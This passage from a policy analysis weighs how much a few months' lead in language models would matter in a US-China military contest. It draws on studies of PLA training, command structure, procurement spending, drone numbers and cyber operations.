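Other tasks require only a certain level of ability, so the gap stops mattering for them once both countries' models reach that level. Turning "search the wood north of the river" into a list of map points may be one such task, since most of the American models at Irvine could already handle simple missions. Chinese developers may be well placed for this kind of work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as competing in areas other than frontier capability, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's policies.

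The value of a few months also depends on when a war might happen. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, links the PLA's AI programme to the goal of matching or surpassing the US armed forces by mid-century. Two months hardly matter over more than twenty years, but they could matter a great deal if a war began just after one side had fielded something the other lacked.

### Training and command

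A unit can receive a weapon without knowing how to use it well. In *Peace Disease*, a study for CSIS, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) argue that equipment and technology do not translate directly into military effectiveness. The title is a term for what happens to an army that hasn't fought for a long time. They used documents and interviewed people from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land.

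Jones and colleagues expect that the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for, such as the tanks that leave the wood before the drone arrives. Ma (2026), in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, reports that observers interviewed for the study thought the Chinese air force, which last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967, was far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.

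The PLA's command structure makes quick decisions harder. A military commander and a political commissar share authority, which strengthens the Communist Party's control but could cause disagreement and delay in combat. Suppose, using invented times, that the PLA needs 20 minutes to find a moving column, 30 to plan an attack, and 60 for the commander and commissar to approve it. An LLM that cut planning to three minutes would reduce the total by about a quarter, from 110 minutes to 83. A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour would still travel more than 40 kilometres in that time. A model twice as fast would save only another minute and a half.

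Joint operations, in which the army, navy, air force and missile units fight as one force, are also difficult for the PLA. It has set up permanent joint commands over the past decade, but Jones and colleagues think the deeper changes in culture and institutions will take continuous effort. The German institute SWP concludes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* that the PLA won't have the necessary joint capabilities until a new generation of commanders takes over. It adds that Xi Jinping has concentrated decisions in his own hands, even though PLA doctrine calls for mission command, in which leaders set a goal and let subordinates decide how to reach it.

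Xi has also removed many senior officers, including members of the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the PLA. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) predicts that the purges will make large joint operations harder to lead but will barely affect ordinary units' ability to fight. If this is right, a drone company could use its weapons about as well as before, but a theatre commander would have more trouble coordinating the company's attack with those of ships and missile units.

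Training is supposed to fix such problems, but PLA exercises are often scripted or too easy. Ma writes that Chinese studies have called heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style", and that a single mistake can end an officer's career. Timothy Heath of RAND reports that the PLA spends up to 40 per cent of its training time on political topics, according to Egypt Independent. An officer trained to follow a script may be reluctant to act on a model's surprising recommendation, or may accept a bad one because nobody has taught him to challenge it.

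Nobody can be sure how well the PLA would fight. RAND (2025) notes that there has been no first-hand evidence since 1979, and that many experts overestimated Russia's ability to overrun Ukraine because its weapons impressed them. The evidence in *Peace Disease* is also limited. Most interviewees did not want to be named, and many came from countries that might have to fight China. They have watched Chinese ships and aircraft at close range but probably know less about what happens inside Chinese headquarters. Jones and colleagues also set out to examine weaknesses, to balance other studies that concentrate on strengths.

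The United States has some of the same problems, and those give neither side an advantage. Its armed forces have recently fought insurgents and smaller powers such as Iraq and Iran rather than another major power. The Chinese defence experts CSET studied worried about network security, communications in an intense war and untrustworthy AI, and the American armed forces appear to face similar obstacles.

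AI could also help with the weaknesses that *Peace Disease* describes, which is the most serious challenge to treating them as fixed limits. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, published in War on the Rocks, Lim (2026) connects the purges with the PLA's growing enthusiasm for AI. Lim argues that Xi is willing to tolerate a depleted high command because he distrusts his commanders and hopes that machines will make up for them. Lim draws on more than 145,000 articles from the PLA's newspaper, where the claim that AI cannot replace commanders appears more and more often. The articles are good evidence of what the party tells its soldiers, but Lim has to infer Xi's motives.

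The PLA may also be improving without AI. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army assessment by T2COM, describes it as a "learning adversary" whose command is rapidly becoming more flexible through intensive exercises against units that play the enemy. T2COM and CSIS are partly describing different things, since an army can improve quickly and still be inexperienced.

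*The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) points to preparations that are easier to verify than the quality of Chinese officers. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, hardened dozens of air bases and rapidly expanded its missile forces. Much of this would help in a war that began with attacks on fixed targets chosen long in advance. Dynamic targeting would matter more after the opening days, once the surviving defenders had moved.

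### Numbers and production

A country with enough drones may not need the best software. The Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimates that the PLA spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026). China first overtook the United States in 2022, by about $3 billion. The consultancy warned that American forces will face an opponent with both more and better weapons if the trend continues (The Jerusalem Post, *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*).

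The United States still spends far more on its military than China does, $954 billion against $336 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI. But a larger share of the American budget pays for operations, maintenance and civilian staff, while China spends a larger share on new equipment.

*China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) reports a reply by Jackie Deal, the consultancy's founder, to the charge that such studies exaggerate. She explained that the consultancy estimated what the United States would have to pay for systems comparable to China's, rather than converting Chinese spending into dollars. In an invented example, a Chinese factory sells the PLA a thousand drones for $20,000 each, or $20 million in total. If a comparable American drone costs $60,000, the consultancy's method would value the purchase at $60 million.

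This is a reasonable way to compare what two armed forces receive, because low Chinese wages don't make a drone less dangerous. But the estimate is too high if Chinese equipment is worse than the American equipment used to price it, for example if a ship has worse sensors or engines. The American total is about $152 billion, and China's lead would disappear if the consultancy had overvalued Chinese equipment by only about 4 per cent. The corruption described in *Peace Disease* could also inflate the estimate, since a defective missile adds to the total but not to the PLA's strength.

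Converting currencies is also difficult. *Estimating China’s Defense Spending* (2024) argues that analysts have greatly inflated China's total by misusing purchasing-power adjustments, which account for lower prices in China. It instead uses separate conversion factors for staff, operations and equipment. In 2022, before this estimate was published, Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, warned more generally that "threat inflation" was a major problem in judging China's forces.

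The estimate also covers annual purchases, not the weapons each country already owns. China's lead from 2022 to 2024 totals $12 billion to $15 billion, at most about a tenth of what the Pentagon buys in one year. A lead of that size would take a long time to outweigh the equipment the United States had accumulated over decades.

For drones, the number each country can build would be more relevant. *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* lists the ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites that China's spending has produced, but gives no separate figure for drones. It also cites an older CSET estimate that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is about 1 per cent of the new figure for all equipment, though the two estimates are years apart and used different methods.

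*Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument from numbers without relying on budgets. The war with Iran badly depleted American stocks of interceptors and guided weapons, which will take years to replace. The paper calls for the Pentagon to buy "precise mass", meaning drones, sensors and related systems that are accurate but cheap enough to lose in large numbers. For a possible war over Taiwan within two years, it favors "good enough" weapons over "exquisite" ones that are sophisticated, expensive and slow to build.

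Numbers can beat quality when a target is defended. Suppose, in another invented example, that a port can shoot down 40 drones. If an attacker sends 100 simple drones, 60 get through, and if 20 per cent of those hit their targets, that makes about 12 hits. If the attacker instead sends 60 better drones, 20 get through, and even with a hit rate of 40 per cent they score only about eight hits. Without the defences, the better drones would do slightly more damage, with 24 hits to 20.

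It is hard to treat production as more important than software, because building more drones doesn't help if they fall below a minimum quality. If jamming causes every simple drone to miss, sending 1,000 achieves no more than sending 100. The number of operators also limits how many drones an army can use. With 500 pilots, it can fly only 500 remotely piloted drones at once, even if it has 10,000 in storage. If one person can manage 96 drones, as CCTV claims for Atlas, about 105 people could manage all 10,000.

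Autonomy could therefore make a large stock of drones much more useful. But the gap in language models has little effect on this kind of autonomy, since Atlas has no reported link to an LLM.

### Cyber operations and planning

The gap has a more direct effect on work that people do at computers, because that work doesn't require a new aircraft or a model small enough to fit on one. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found that the PLA wants AI for command, intelligence and cyber operations as well as for weapons. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic showed that an open Chinese model could build complete exploits.

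In cyber operations, a few months could decide whether an attack works. Suppose a new American model finds a serious flaw in a military network, and the network's staff need five months to repair it everywhere. Chinese attackers who get a comparable model after four months have a month to use the flaw, but after eight months they are too late. With the lags of four to seven months that UK AISI measured for open models, the attackers could get their model either before or after the repair is finished.

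This example assumes that the Americans look for the flaw and repair it promptly, and that Chinese attackers don't find it some other way. Better Chinese models would also help China protect its own networks. *Peace Disease* recommends attacking PLA networks in wartime with cyber, electronic and other weapons to confuse commanders, and better protection could make that harder. But an LLM running on those networks would be one more thing the Americans could disrupt.

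Bad information is a bigger obstacle to planning than the quality of the model. Chinese intelligence officers are often reluctant to contradict their leaders, according to *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025), an analysis from the American think tank FPRI. Planning software trained on censored reports could lead Beijing to overestimate its strength before a war over Taiwan.

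*Peace Disease* describes falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records, which would cause the same problem at lower levels. If the records list 90 of 100 launchers as ready and only 60 work, a planner that relies on them will assign 30 launchers that can't fire. A more capable model might notice suspicious records, but it couldn't tell which launchers work unless someone inspected them. A cleverer plan might do worse, because it would leave fewer launchers in reserve.

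Officers also need the authority to act on the software's recommendations. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit how much it gains from AI that supports commanders. A local commander who receives a better plan within a minute gains little if he must wait hours for permission to use it. China's leaders might instead use the software themselves to direct distant units in more detail than a human staff could manage, but they would then depend heavily on communications that the United States would try to cut.
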